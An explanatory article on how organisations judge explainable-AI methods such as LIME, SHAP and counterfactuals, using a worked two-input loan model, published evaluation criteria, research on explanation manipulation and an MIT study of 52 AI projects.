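# How organisations judge whether explanations of AI are good enough

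## What an AI explanation is and what an organisation needs it for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for showing people why an AI system produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. The need for such explanations predates the term. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace it to MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s with a component that explained its advice. At the time, programmers usually wrote a system's rules by hand. Many current models derive their rules from data and spread them over thousands of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, so nobody can simply look them up. Organisations that use such models still have to decide when to rely on them and answer for the errors.

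### One model, five questions

Suppose a lender has trained a model that takes a loan application and returns the probability that the applicant will default. For one applicant it returns 0.60, and the lender refuses the loan. At least five people have reason to ask about the model, and they want to know different things.

The developer wants to know whether what the model has learned will hold outside the training data. A good test score is not enough to show this. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The paper's explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. A credit model could similarly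 rely on an application number that happened to correlate with repayment.

An explanation of one refusal is of little use to the independent validator, who had no part in building the model. Validation covers how the model behaves across all applicants, including the groups for whom it does badly, and whether the explanations themselves are reliable.

The loan officer has a single file and must accept the 0.60 or override it. To decide, the officer needs the main factors in this case and a list of what the model leaves out, because the officer may know things that are not in the data. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a similar problem in American courts. COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, does not take into account how serious the current crime is. Judges have to consider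 that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know they have to.

The refused applicant wants an explanation for other purposes. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) name three: to understand why the decision was made, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what would have to change to get a different result next time. They argue that none of these requires describing the model's internal logic.

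The executive who approves the model's use will probably never see this application, but has to know what the model is for, how much its errors could cost, who would notice them and who can switch it off. An executive who is uneasy about black boxes may hold back a model that works.

An answer written for one of these people often doesn't help another. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit officer who receives the 20 most important factors behind a score as numerical contributions, cannot interpret them, and concludes that the model is unreliable. The officer then ignores predictions that would have improved the bank's lending. Interviews suggest that practitioners know about this problem. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 14 practitioners at 11 companies, most of them German. They often used standard explanation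 software to understand models themselves, but they usually had to tailor something else for other audiences, and communicating with non-technical people was a recurring problem. One data scientist's reason for persisting was that "the business leader has to approve the decision".

### Why a model is opaque

A model is opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Rudin distinguishes two causes, secrecy and complexity. A third cause is that people lack the technical training to understand the model.

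When the lender buys its risk score from a vendor that will not disclose the formula, the obstacle is secrecy. The formula itself may be simple. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. The remedy is to require disclosure by contract or by law. The vendor need not make the formula public, because a validator can read it under a confidentiality agreement.

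Even a published formula can be opaque to people without the training to read it. A loan officer, for example, may struggle with a regression equation that a statistician reads easily. Ribeiro and colleagues treat interpretability as relative to an audience, and suggest that laypeople may do better with a short list of weighted factors than with the diagrams specialists use. Teaching people to read explanations helps, as does presenting the explanations more plainly.

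Some models are too complex for even experts to understand directly. If the lender published every weight in a large neural network, its own developers could not trace a refusal by reading them. The lender then has to use a simpler model or study the complex one indirectly. It helps to establish whether the obstacle is secrecy or complexity before spending money, since explanation software will not reveal a formula that a vendor keeps secret, and publishing the source code will not make a neural network understandable.

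### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

Some models are designed to be readable. A short list of if-then rules or a points table with a few inputs serves as its own explanation, if the reader understands the inputs. The alternative is to train a complex model and then use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of its outputs.

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for readable models, and denies that these are generally less accurate. On structured data with meaningful inputs, which describes most loan applications, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the results, they went on to correct the data, and performance improved significantly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified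 Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe, by contrast, that on large modern datasets the most accurate models are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. A lender can build both kinds of model on its own data and measure the difference in accuracy without settling the general dispute.

Rudin also argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, where faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and the lender could use it instead. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. An explanation can also match the model's predictions without describing how the model made them. Because criminal history is correlated with race in American data, a simple stand-in model could reproduce another model's predictions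 quite well by using race, even if the original never used it.

This argument is strongest against a single simple stand-in for a whole model. Many post-hoc methods cover less than that. A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour. The two can differ and both be correct. For example, income may matter most across all the lender's applicants, while late payments decide this application. A local explanation only has to be accurate for the case it explains and similar ones, so it gives the validator very little assurance about the next thousand cases.

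### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations work

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, a method that tests how a model behaves around one case. It generates many altered copies of the application with some of the inputs switched off, runs each copy through the model and records the predictions. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those predictions, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily and keeping only a few inputs. The weights in that sum are the explanation. LIME only needs to query the model, so it works without access to the model's internals. It assumes that a straight-line approximation is reasonable near the applicant. If the model's behaviour there is far from a straight line, there may be no faithful explanation of this form.

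SHAP, which comes from Lundberg and Lee, also gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction; both methods are forms of feature attribution. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players who contributed to it. Take a version of the lender's model with two inputs, debt (D) and late payments (L). Let v(S) be the predicted default risk when the inputs in the set S take the applicant's own values and the model's output is averaged over a reference group for the rest. Suppose that:

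- v(none) = 0.10, the average prediction for the reference group
- v(D) = 0.30
- v(L) = 0.20
- v(D,L) = 0.60, the applicant's actual score

The method divides the rise of 0.50 between the two inputs. The amount each input adds depends on which enters first, so the method calculates that amount for both orders and takes the average.

| Order of entry | Credit to debt | Credit to late payments |
|---|---|---|
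| Debt first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Late payments first | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Debt receives 0.30 and late payments 0.20, which together account for the full 0.50. With n inputs, the credit for input i is the sum, over every set S of the other inputs, of

[|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs it equals one half each time, as in the table.

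The total hides an interaction between debt and late payments. Debt alone adds 0.20 to the risk, and late payments alone add 0.10. The remaining 0.20 arises only when the two occur together, and the Shapley rule splits it evenly between them. If the applicant's debt were typical of the reference group, the risk would fall by 0.40, from 0.60 to 0.20, rather than by the 0.30 a reader might expect from seeing "debt: 0.30".

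Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only this division meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get no credit, and an input's credit must not fall when a change in the model makes its contribution larger or leaves it the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the answer is unique only after someone has fixed v, and that this choice has consequences. People sometimes overlook this and take the proof to mean that SHAP gives the one correct answer. Fixing v includes choosing the starting value, which is typically an average output or the output for some baseline input (*The Explanation Game*, 2019). If the lender compared this applicant with a riskier group whose average prediction was 0.25, there would be only 0.35 to divide.

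Explanations can also vary because of how software computes the values. Twenty inputs have more than a million possible combinations, so the software often estimates the values from samples. Martens and colleagues warn that two runs with different random seeds can then produce different lists of important inputs, which is a failure of stability.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to change, rather than dividing credit among the inputs. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. A program finds such statements by searching for altered versions of the application that the model would accept, prioritising those closest to the original. There are usually several, and the closest is not always the most useful, since an applicant can pay down a debt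 but cannot become younger. The lender can also mislead applicants by choosing which ones to disclose. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that tells an applicant about income, job tenure and loan size without disclosing that a change of gender alone would have reversed the decision.

Part of Rudin's objection does not apply to a counterfactual, because anyone who can query the model can run the altered application and see whether the output changes. But a counterfactual describes only the model, so it does not show that a person earning £45,000 would repay.

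### Trust, reliance and adequacy

Organisations often hope that explanations will make people trust a system. Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on the system, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish the two because they can differ. A clerk may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. They define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

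Explanations can raise trust without improving decisions, as a small example shows. A loan officer reviews ten applications, and the model's recommendation is right for seven. Without explanations, the officer follows five of the seven correct recommendations and catches two of the three errors, which makes seven good decisions. The lender then adds a fluent explanation to every recommendation. The officer reports more trust and follows all ten, which still makes seven good decisions but leaves all three of the model's errors uncaught.

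He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, found a similar pattern among 306 people who judged loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. With a dashboard of explanations, average agreement with the AI rose from 74% to 86%, and scores rose on one of three trust scales, which measured how understandable and predictable the system seemed. Accuracy went from 62% to 65%, but the differences in accuracy across the experiment were not statistically significant. When participants had been right at first and the AI was wrong, those with the dashboard kept their own answer about half as often as those who saw no explanations. A chatbot built on a large language model made this even worse. One likely reason is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without weighing its content, as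 they did in an experiment cited in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

Trust ratings alone would not have revealed the problem, because they don't measure whether people make better decisions. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports another loan-approval experiment, in which average trust on a five-point scale rose from 2.98 without explanations to 4.22 with interactive ones. Novices were the most affected. A lender could read that increase as success even if decisions had not improved.

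Explanations sometimes improve decisions. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, gave 288 people eight loan requests each. Counterfactual explanations made participants more accurate, while feature-based explanations did not. Participants found the counterfactual explanations harder to understand, so asking staff which explanation is clearest may select the wrong one. The effect also depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations raised people's confidence on visual puzzles but not their accuracy. On questions from a law-school admission test, explanations written by a language model raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. Participants still left more than half of the AI's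 mistakes uncorrected. Most of this evidence comes from people with no professional stake in the task. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, so it is less certain how trained loan officers would behave.

These results support judging an explanation by its intended use. An explanation is adequate if it is accurate and understandable enough for a specified person to make a specified decision, given the harm an error would do. Accuracy includes faithfulness and stability, for which researchers and standards bodies have proposed tests. Adequacy therefore depends on the reader and the stakes as much as on the method. The two Shapley figures, 0.30 for debt and 0.20 for late payments, may be adequate for a developer checking that the model uses both inputs in the expected direction, but they are inadequate for the applicant, who cannot use them to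 work out how much debt to pay off before applying again.

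## Published criteria for explanations, applied to one loan model

Three sets of published criteria cover most of what an organisation needs to measure to judge whether an explanation is accurate and understandable enough. They are four principles from a US standards institute, twelve properties that computer scientists drew from a review of their field, and two robustness criteria from philosophers of science. None includes a pass mark, so each organisation has to set its own.

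The two-input loan model is small enough to test all the published criteria on. It gave the applicant a default risk of 0.60, against a reference-group average of 0.10, and SHAP attributed 0.30 of the difference to debt and 0.20 to late payments. Suppose the reference group is all applicants, and the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is 0.25 or higher.

### NIST's four principles

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wrote their principles for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute. They accept that some AI systems need no explanation. For systems that do, they propose:

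- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand the explanations.
- Explanation accuracy: an explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, accurately reflects the system's process, or both.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

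The explanation principle sets no standard of quality. The lender meets it by printing the two credits on every file, even if the numbers are invented, and fails it only if files go out without reasons.

To test whether explanations are meaningful, researchers have asked people to predict a model's output for a new or altered case, measured how quickly and accurately people decide when given an explanation, or collected ratings. The lender could show its officers the two credits and ask what the score would be if this applicant's debt were typical of the reference group. An officer who subtracts debt's credit will answer 0.30 instead of 0.20 and wrongly conclude that the lender would still refuse the loan. If many officers make that mistake, the explanation fails for this purpose, even if they find it clear. Adding detail may not help. Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment in which people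 predicted a model's outputs better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because the fuller version overloaded them.

Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy. If the applicant would have repaid, the model was wrong, but the explanation could still be right about why it returned 0.60. The lender would test the explanation by changing inputs and recording how the score changes. The principle allows simplification, so "mainly your debt" may be accurate enough for the applicant but far too coarse for the validator.

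A system can exceed its knowledge limits because a case lies outside its domain or because its confidence is too low. To check the first, the lender could submit applications from companies to a model meant for individuals, or applications with debts ten times larger than any in the training data, and count how many the system still scores. Confidence is harder to test. A score of 0.60 could be based on three thousand similar borrowers or only three, so the lender would need a separate estimate of uncertainty and a rule for passing uncertain applications to a loan officer. Phillips and colleagues found little research on evaluating knowledge limits and offer no test, so firms have to design their own.

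*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* also applies its principles to people, and concludes that people's explanations of their own judgments are largely unreliable. So replacing the model with an experienced loan officer would not necessarily give applicants more accurate reasons.

### The Co-12 properties

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) offers more specific measurements. It reviews 361 papers from major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and describes the quality of an explanation using twelve properties, the "Co-12". Six mainly concern an explanation's content, three its presentation and three its user. A lender could apply them with the measurements below.

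| Group | Property | What the lender would measure | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness: faithfulness to the model | How far the score falls when each input takes the reference group's values | The input with more credit produces the smaller fall |
| Content | Completeness: how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers | The score when only the stated reasons remain | The refusal turns into an approval |
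| Content | Consistency: identical inputs have identical explanations | The difference between two runs on one file | The credits change |
| Content | Continuity: similar inputs have similar explanations | Explanations for two applicants with the same score and almost the same debt | The main reason switches |
| Content | Contrastivity: the explanation separates this outcome from others | Reasons for refusals compared with reasons for approvals | Both lists are the same |
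| Content | Covariate complexity: how complex the features and their interactions are | Whether staff can define each input, and how much risk arises only from combinations | Staff cannot say what the model counts as debt |
| Presentation | Compactness: the explanation's size | The number of reasons | Readers cannot take them all in |
| Presentation | Composition: format and organisation | Reading errors with figures, sentences and charts | Readers regularly misread the chosen format |
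| Presentation | Confidence: whether probability information is present and accurate | The default rate among past borrowers who scored about 0.60 | The rate is far from 60% |
| User | Context: relevance to the user's needs | The time and money an applicant would need to act on the reason | The applicant cannot act on it |
| User | Coherence: agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs | Experienced officers' ratings of plausibility | Officers cannot reconcile it with what they know of lending |
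| User | Controllability: whether the user can influence the explanation | Whether an officer can enter a different debt and see the effect | The officer can only read a fixed text |

The correctness test in the table is what Nauta and colleagues call single deletion. Replacing debt with the reference group's values lowers the score by 0.40, from 0.60 to 0.20, and doing the same for late payments lowers it by 0.30. The explanation passes because debt has more credit and causes the larger fall. It would fail a stricter version that requires the credits to be proportional to the falls, because the credits are in the ratio 0.30 to 0.20 and the falls are in the ratio 0.40 to 0.30. The ratios differ because deletion counts the whole interaction between debt and late payments against each input, while the Shapley rule splits it between them. A lender that insisted on exact proportions would therefore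 reject a correct calculation.

To test completeness, the lender keeps one input and neutralises the other. With debt alone the risk is 0.30 and the loan is still refused, while with late payments alone the risk is 0.20 and the loan is approved. An explanation that mentions only debt is therefore enough to account for the refusal, but one that mentions only late payments is not.

A known weakness of deletion is that it can produce combinations of inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the model's response to these may mean little. The lender can therefore also run the explanation software on a model it fully understands, such as a points table, and check that the credit given to each input matches its points. It can also scramble the loan model's internal parameters and see whether the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same cannot have depended on what the model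 learned, though one that changes may still be wrong.

Nauta and colleagues insist on separating correctness from coherence, and firms have good reason to do the same. If the model had learned from faulty records to treat low debt as a sign of risk, a faithful explanation would look absurd to a loan officer, who could not tell from its appearance whether the model or the explanation was at fault. A lender that chose its explanation software by plausibility might discard the tool that had revealed the problem.

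### Robust explanations and robust methods

An explanation of a complex model usually can't be checked against a known correct one. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose checking for consistency instead, as scientists do when they repeat a measurement with different instruments. They define robustness separately for methods and for explanations.

An explanation method is robust only if it gives similar explanations for similar cases and distinct explanations for distinct cases. Let z₁ and z₂ be two applications together with their scores, X(z) the explanation of a case, d′ the distance between two cases and d the distance between two explanations. The conditions are:

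- if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ
- if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

An explanation is robust only if different methods with the same goal give the same explanation for the same case, and distinct explanations for distinct cases. Let Y be a second method and φ a conversion that puts its results on the same scale as X:

- d(X(z₁), φ(Y(z₁))) < κ
- if d′(z₁, z₂) > γ, then d(X(z₁), φ(Y(z₂))) > κ′

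The remaining Greek letters are tolerances that depend on the context. Both criteria also have versions for explanations of whole models. Two very different applicants may be refused for the same reasons, so Schuster and Boge allow a weaker form of the conditions on distinct cases, which requires only that near-identical explanations be sufficiently improbable.

The lender might convert all explanations into percentages showing how much each factor contributed to the model's output, and set a tolerance of ten percentage points. SHAP attributes 60% to debt, so the two methods would agree if LIME attributed 55% to it, but the explanation would fail if LIME attributed only 35%. To test SHAP by itself, the lender would compare the applicant with two others. One would have the same score and £10 more debt, and the explanation should be almost the same. The other would have ordinary debt and many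 late payments, and the explanation should be quite different.

The conditions on distinct cases catch faults that a simple stability test would miss. Software that attributed 60% of every refusal to debt would pass such a test, and two such programs would always agree, but their explanations would be useless. Schuster and Boge point to a similar failure in saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's output. In one study, most types of map looked very similar whether the network was trained or had random settings.

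The distance between cases can include their scores as well as their inputs. If the loan model's prediction jumped from 0.35 to 0.60 at the third late payment, two applicants who differed only in that payment would have very different scores. A method that gave them the same explanation would hide the jump.

On Schuster and Boge's account, a firm should test each method separately before comparing methods, because unreliable methods may agree by chance. They treat robustness as necessary for trust, but not as proof that an explanation is correct. Their study is conceptual, and they leave open how closely passing these tests correlates with being correct. A lender should also set its tolerances before it sees any results, because otherwise it can always choose ones that its preferred software meets.

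### Why the reference group needs a justification

An analyst at the lender now changes the reference group from all applicants to the borrowers the lender approved last year. These borrowers tend to carry more debt than the average applicant but rarely pay late. The model and the applicant have not changed.

| | All applicants | Approved borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| v(none), the group's average | 0.10 | 0.05 |
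| v(D), with the applicant's debt | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| v(L), with the applicant's late payments | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| v(D,L), the applicant's score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Credit to debt | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Credit to late payments | 0.20 | 0.35 |

With the new group, debt adds 0.15 if it enters first and 0.25 if it enters second, an average of 0.20. Late payments add 0.30 or 0.40, an average of 0.35, so the main reason for the refusal has changed from debt to late payments.

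Both calculations are right. One set of credits explains why this person looks riskier than a typical applicant, and the other explains the comparison with approved borrowers. Approved borrowers owe more than typical applicants, so this person's debt stands out less among them. The late payments stand out more.

The published tests do not help the lender choose, because they also depend on a reference group. With approved borrowers as the reference, neutralising late payments lowers the score by 0.40 to 0.20, so debt alone would lead to an approval. Neutralising debt lowers the score by only 0.25 to 0.35, so late payments alone are enough for a refusal. Each explanation therefore passes the correctness and completeness tests with its own reference group and would fail them with the other. Schuster and Boge's comparison between methods does not help either, because it applies only to methods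 with the same goal, and these two calculations arguably have different goals.

Phillips and colleagues describe SHAP as comparing each input with a "default value". The choice of comparison can affect what applicants do, although the term can make it sound like a technical setting. An applicant who hears that debt was the main reason may pay some off, while one who hears that it was late payments may wait for a better record. A lender that found one reason awkward could also get the other by changing the comparison group, without altering any scores.

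The lender therefore needs to base its choice of reference group on the reader's question. Comparing against all applicants makes sense for a validator, because the model has to score all of them. Approved borrowers may suit a refused applicant who wants to know why others succeeded. The lender should record its choice before running the software, then rerun the explanations for a sample of refusals with another defensible group. If the main reason changes in a large share of them, the lender should not present that reason to applicants as a fact about the model.

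### Disagreement between methods

Researchers had documented a broader version of this problem by 2022. According to Habiba and colleagues, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about what they considered disagreement between explanations, then measured it across several datasets, models and explanation methods. Schuster and Boge cite research in which SHAP and LIME rarely agreed.

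Methods disagree partly because they calculate different things. The lender could credit each input with the risk it adds by itself, the risk that disappears when it is neutralised, or the Shapley average of the two. With all applicants as the reference group, these formulas give debt 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30, and late payments 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, so debt ranks first under all three. If the reference group is approved borrowers instead, late payments rank first under all three. In this model the reference group decides the order and the formula affects only the size of the credits, so a lender that compared only formulas would not find out that the order can change. In a model with dozens of correlated inputs, the formula can change the order as well.

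Agreement between methods has since become a separate measure of quality. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of models that classify data recorded over time, includes it among its tests. Following Nauta and colleagues, the study treats agreement as evidence of coherence, which is a weaker claim than correctness because two methods that share a flaw can agree and both be wrong.

### Models built to produce misleading explanations

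Other researchers showed that a model's owner could deliberately manipulate its explanations. Slack and colleagues, whose work Phillips and colleagues summarise, built a wrapper that left a model's decisions on real cases unchanged but altered its responses to slightly modified ones. LIME relies on modified cases, so its explanations described behaviour that real people never encountered. Aïvodji and colleagues demonstrated "fairwashing", in which an owner publicly explains an unfair model using readable models that approximate it but are much fairer. Anders and colleagues, whom Nauta and colleagues cite, showed in theory that for any classifier, someone can build another that gives the same outputs on all the data but has arbitrarily manipulated explanations.

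In the two-input model, the deception requires changing only two figures. The score of 0.60 and the group average of 0.10 come from real applications, but v(D) and v(L) come from hybrids, which combine this applicant's debt or late payments with someone else's data. Suppose a vendor's model detects hybrids and scores them so that v(D) is 0.10 and v(L) is 0.60. Debt then adds nothing in either order, and late payments receive the whole 0.50. Real applicants' scores stay the same, but the explanation no longer shows that debt affects them, and a vendor could hide gender discrimination in the same way.

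Single deletion would not expose this, because it uses the same hybrids. Neutralising debt leaves the score at 0.60, as a credit of zero implies. The lender would do better to compare real applicants with similar late payments and different debts, because the vendor cannot disguise these applicants' scores without changing actual decisions. But the comparison needs enough such applicants and becomes difficult when a model has many inputs.

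### The argument of *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* and a reply

A provider can often choose among several true explanations, so it may not need to rig one. A 2025 warning by Martens and colleagues centres on this freedom. They argue that what makes an explanation good depends on who wants it, for what purpose and in what setting, so there is no general standard for software to meet. Even under a particular standard, several explanations of one prediction can qualify. Many researchers nevertheless define an input's importance technically and build software to calculate it, paying little attention to the people who will read the result.

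Martens and colleagues expect such explanations to have one or more of seven faults: they may be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent to their reader, unnecessary, cherry-picked, or revealing of private or proprietary information. The consequences they list include bad decisions, misplaced distrust, disclosed information and wasted money. A bank discloses its threshold if it tells an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have secured the loan. A card company that says it flagged a payment for being a round amount teaches fraudsters to avoid round amounts. Explaining 100 million card transactions a day at one cent each would cost $1 million daily, mostly for customers who did not want an explanation. Martens and colleagues conclude that a poor explanation could do more harm than a prediction without one, and they favour requiring developers to disclose such risks to regulators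 in advance.

The paper's examples are hypothetical, and it does not estimate how often these harms occur. A good reply to the argument about standards is that a lender does not need a definition that suits every reader. Once it has specified the reader, the decision and the reference group, it can test for most of the seven faults. Altering inputs can expose an unfaithful explanation, and a second run can expose an unstable one. If officers cannot predict how the model would respond to a different level of debt, the explanation is incoherent to them or irrelevant to their task. Withholding explanations would also leave the model's errors in place and make them harder to find. Martens and colleagues call XAI vital but object to its indiscriminate use, so the disagreement is mostly about whether firms will do this testing and whether anyone will check.

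The reply is weakest on cherry-picking. The counterfactual that cited income and job tenure but hid the role of gender could still have been faithful, stable and easy to understand. Tests of the explanations applicants receive don't cover the ones they never see, so the lender has to control the selection itself, with a fixed rule for which counterfactual to disclose and a validator who can examine the rest. Better tests also won't stop explanations from revealing too much, since a more accurate explanation can disclose more.

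### How practitioners judge explanations

People who invent explanation methods have often tested them lightly. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced a method, and a third of these offered only examples that looked convincing. Only 22% included a study with users, and fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the relevant field. Papers that measured quality mostly covered one or two of the twelve properties. Practice was improving by 2020, when the review's coverage ends, but a firm that adopts a popular method cannot assume that its inventors checked the properties the firm cares about.

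Firms also have no common procedure for checking explanations. Seven of the 14 practitioners Habiba and colleagues interviewed said the lack of standard approaches was a problem, and they described deciding case by case. Some met clients to find out what they would accept as an explanation. One, an AI safety expert at a car company, combined explanations with a pilot test. This expert thought that measures of performance and robustness that users could understand would serve them better than an account of the algorithm. Meetings can establish whether an explanation is meaningful to clients, but clients cannot tell whether it is faithful to the model.

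The practitioners also considered drawbacks of explainability that the published criteria mostly leave out. Nine mentioned security or privacy. One of them, who had worked on detecting car insurance fraud, worried that detailed reasons would help fraudsters exploit the system. Seven said that making a model more explainable often meant accepting lower accuracy, which Rudin would dispute for data like loan applications. Six mentioned computing time, development effort or other effects on performance.

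For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) later interviewed 15 people in industry and universities who work on software that processes human language. The methods interviewees mentioned most were SHAP and LIME. Eleven of the 15 said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. The sample is small and includes academics, so this figure can't be generalised to industry as a whole. They were dissatisfied because they wanted explanations that were faithful and simple, but had trouble establishing whether they had them. They lacked agreed measures, benchmarks for comparing methods, and examples in which people had marked the correct reasons for an output.

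Some of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed hoped that more datasets with human-marked reasons would provide the missing correct answers to check explanations against. Those datasets would mainly test what Nauta and colleagues call coherence, which here means whether an explanation matches the reasons a person would give. But a model can reach the right answer for reasons no person would give. If a system rejected an insurance claim because of a quirk in the form's wording, a faithful explanation would cite the wording and score badly against the human-marked reasons, while an unfaithful one that cited the damage to the car might score well.

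## Microsoft and the MIT study of 52 AI projects

Without agreed tests, a project team must work out what will satisfy the colleagues who approve or use its model. From 2019, researchers at the MIT Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), a business-school group funded by companies, studied how teams do this. They call an organisation's practices for building confidence in AI its AI explanation capability (AIX). They illustrate it with a Microsoft model that predicts how many people will be in an office building.

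### Why executives hesitated

Wixom, Someh and colleagues (2020) report in *Explanation* that the centre asked members of its data advisory board to name the top three impediments to AI adoption in their companies. The board had 95 executives from 67 large companies, and 53 of them, from 50 organisations, answered in early 2019. The reported response rate of 75% is the share of companies that responded, and the rate among executives was 56%.

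Many answers were about problems that any data project can have, such as poor data, old systems and a shortage of skilled staff. Other answers were specific to AI. One executive wrote of "Fear of 'the black box'" and expected a company in a high-risk industry to wait a long time before using technology that learns by itself and reduces human involvement. Another said employees hesitated to trust an AI over the "good old-fashioned brain power" of a marketer or analyst. A third said that "AI by its very nature is imperfect".

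People who cannot follow a model can't tell whether a particular result is wrong, because a bad prediction looks like a good one until the outcome is known. They can't tell whether the result is lawful either, and Wixom and colleagues warn that a model nobody can trace could be violating regulations. Because the model applies patterns from past cases to new ones, they also can't tell when a new case is one it can't handle well. A manager can ask an experienced analyst all these questions, although the answers may be less reliable than they sound. If the model is a black box, the manager can only ask the data scientists, some of whom may not know.

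The manager still has to answer for the errors, so holding back can be sensible. Uncertainty about the rules can also make companies hold back. One executive complained that unclear policies on consent, privacy and ethics had led the company to shut off data scientists' access to data and send every request to its legal, risk and compliance staff.

The comments are good evidence of what data executives believed was slowing AI down, but weaker evidence of how staff behave. The executives were often describing other people, and a retailer's experiment suggests that staff may follow advice they don't understand more readily than advice they do.

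### Four problems and four practices

Someh and Wixom then studied what project teams were doing about these worries. Between the third quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, they conducted 100 interviews about 52 AI projects, speaking to 49 data scientists, 38 domain experts (people who know the work a model is meant to support) and 13 consultants from 48 companies. *Building AI Explanation Capability for the AI-Powered Organization*, a July 2022 briefing by Someh, Wixom and Beath, matches each of four problems with a set of practices. The 2020 paper had proposed the same practices but used different names for the problems.

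| Problem, 2020 | Problem, 2022 | Practice | What the team tries to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | Model opacity | Decision tracing | How the model gets from inputs to outputs |
| Malleable | Model drift | Bias remediation | Whether the data and results represent reality, and still do |
| Iffy | Mindless application | Boundary setting | When people can act on an output and when they should hold back |
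| Unproven | Unproven value | Value formulation | What each group gains, at what cost and risk |

Decision tracing, as Wixom and colleagues describe it, can involve using a method such as LIME, running a competing model, or comparing the results with those of the existing manual process. Some teams accept a less precise model, such as a simple decision tree, because people can follow it. If the lender built a competing model and it also gave the applicant a default risk of about 0.60, the score would be more credible, but the loan officer still wouldn't know the reasons for it.

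Bias remediation starts with the training data. Statistical tests can find missing values or a group with too few cases. They are less useful when the records are complete but reflect past discrimination, so teams ask domain experts to review the model's results. Wixom and colleagues recommend revalidating models regularly after launch, because bad data can enter later and the world can change.

Boundary setting means deciding how to act on the probability a model outputs. Teams measure the model's errors, have experts review its results and choose cautious thresholds. The lender, for example, might automate clear cases but send every score between 0.20 and 0.35 to an officer. A Danish public agency found that limits like these can sometimes make a black box acceptable even though nobody can fully explain it.

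Value formulation means showing each group, in terms it cares about, why the project is worth its cost. One executive in the 2019 discussion said that senior colleagues thought AI was "cool" but hesitated to shift money to it from traditional spending. The 2020 paper advises teams to ignore AI where a dashboard or a simple regression would meet the need.

The new labels changed the meaning as well as the tone. "Malleable" meant that a model learns whatever its data contain, good or bad. "Drift" normally means that a model becomes less accurate as conditions change, yet the 2022 briefing also uses it to introduce bias that comes from the original training data. A credit model trained on discriminatory decisions is biased from its first day, so a company that took "drift" literally might check for bias too late. The change from "iffy" to "mindless application" is more helpful because it moves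 attention from the uncertainty of the output, which a team can't remove entirely, to how people use that output.

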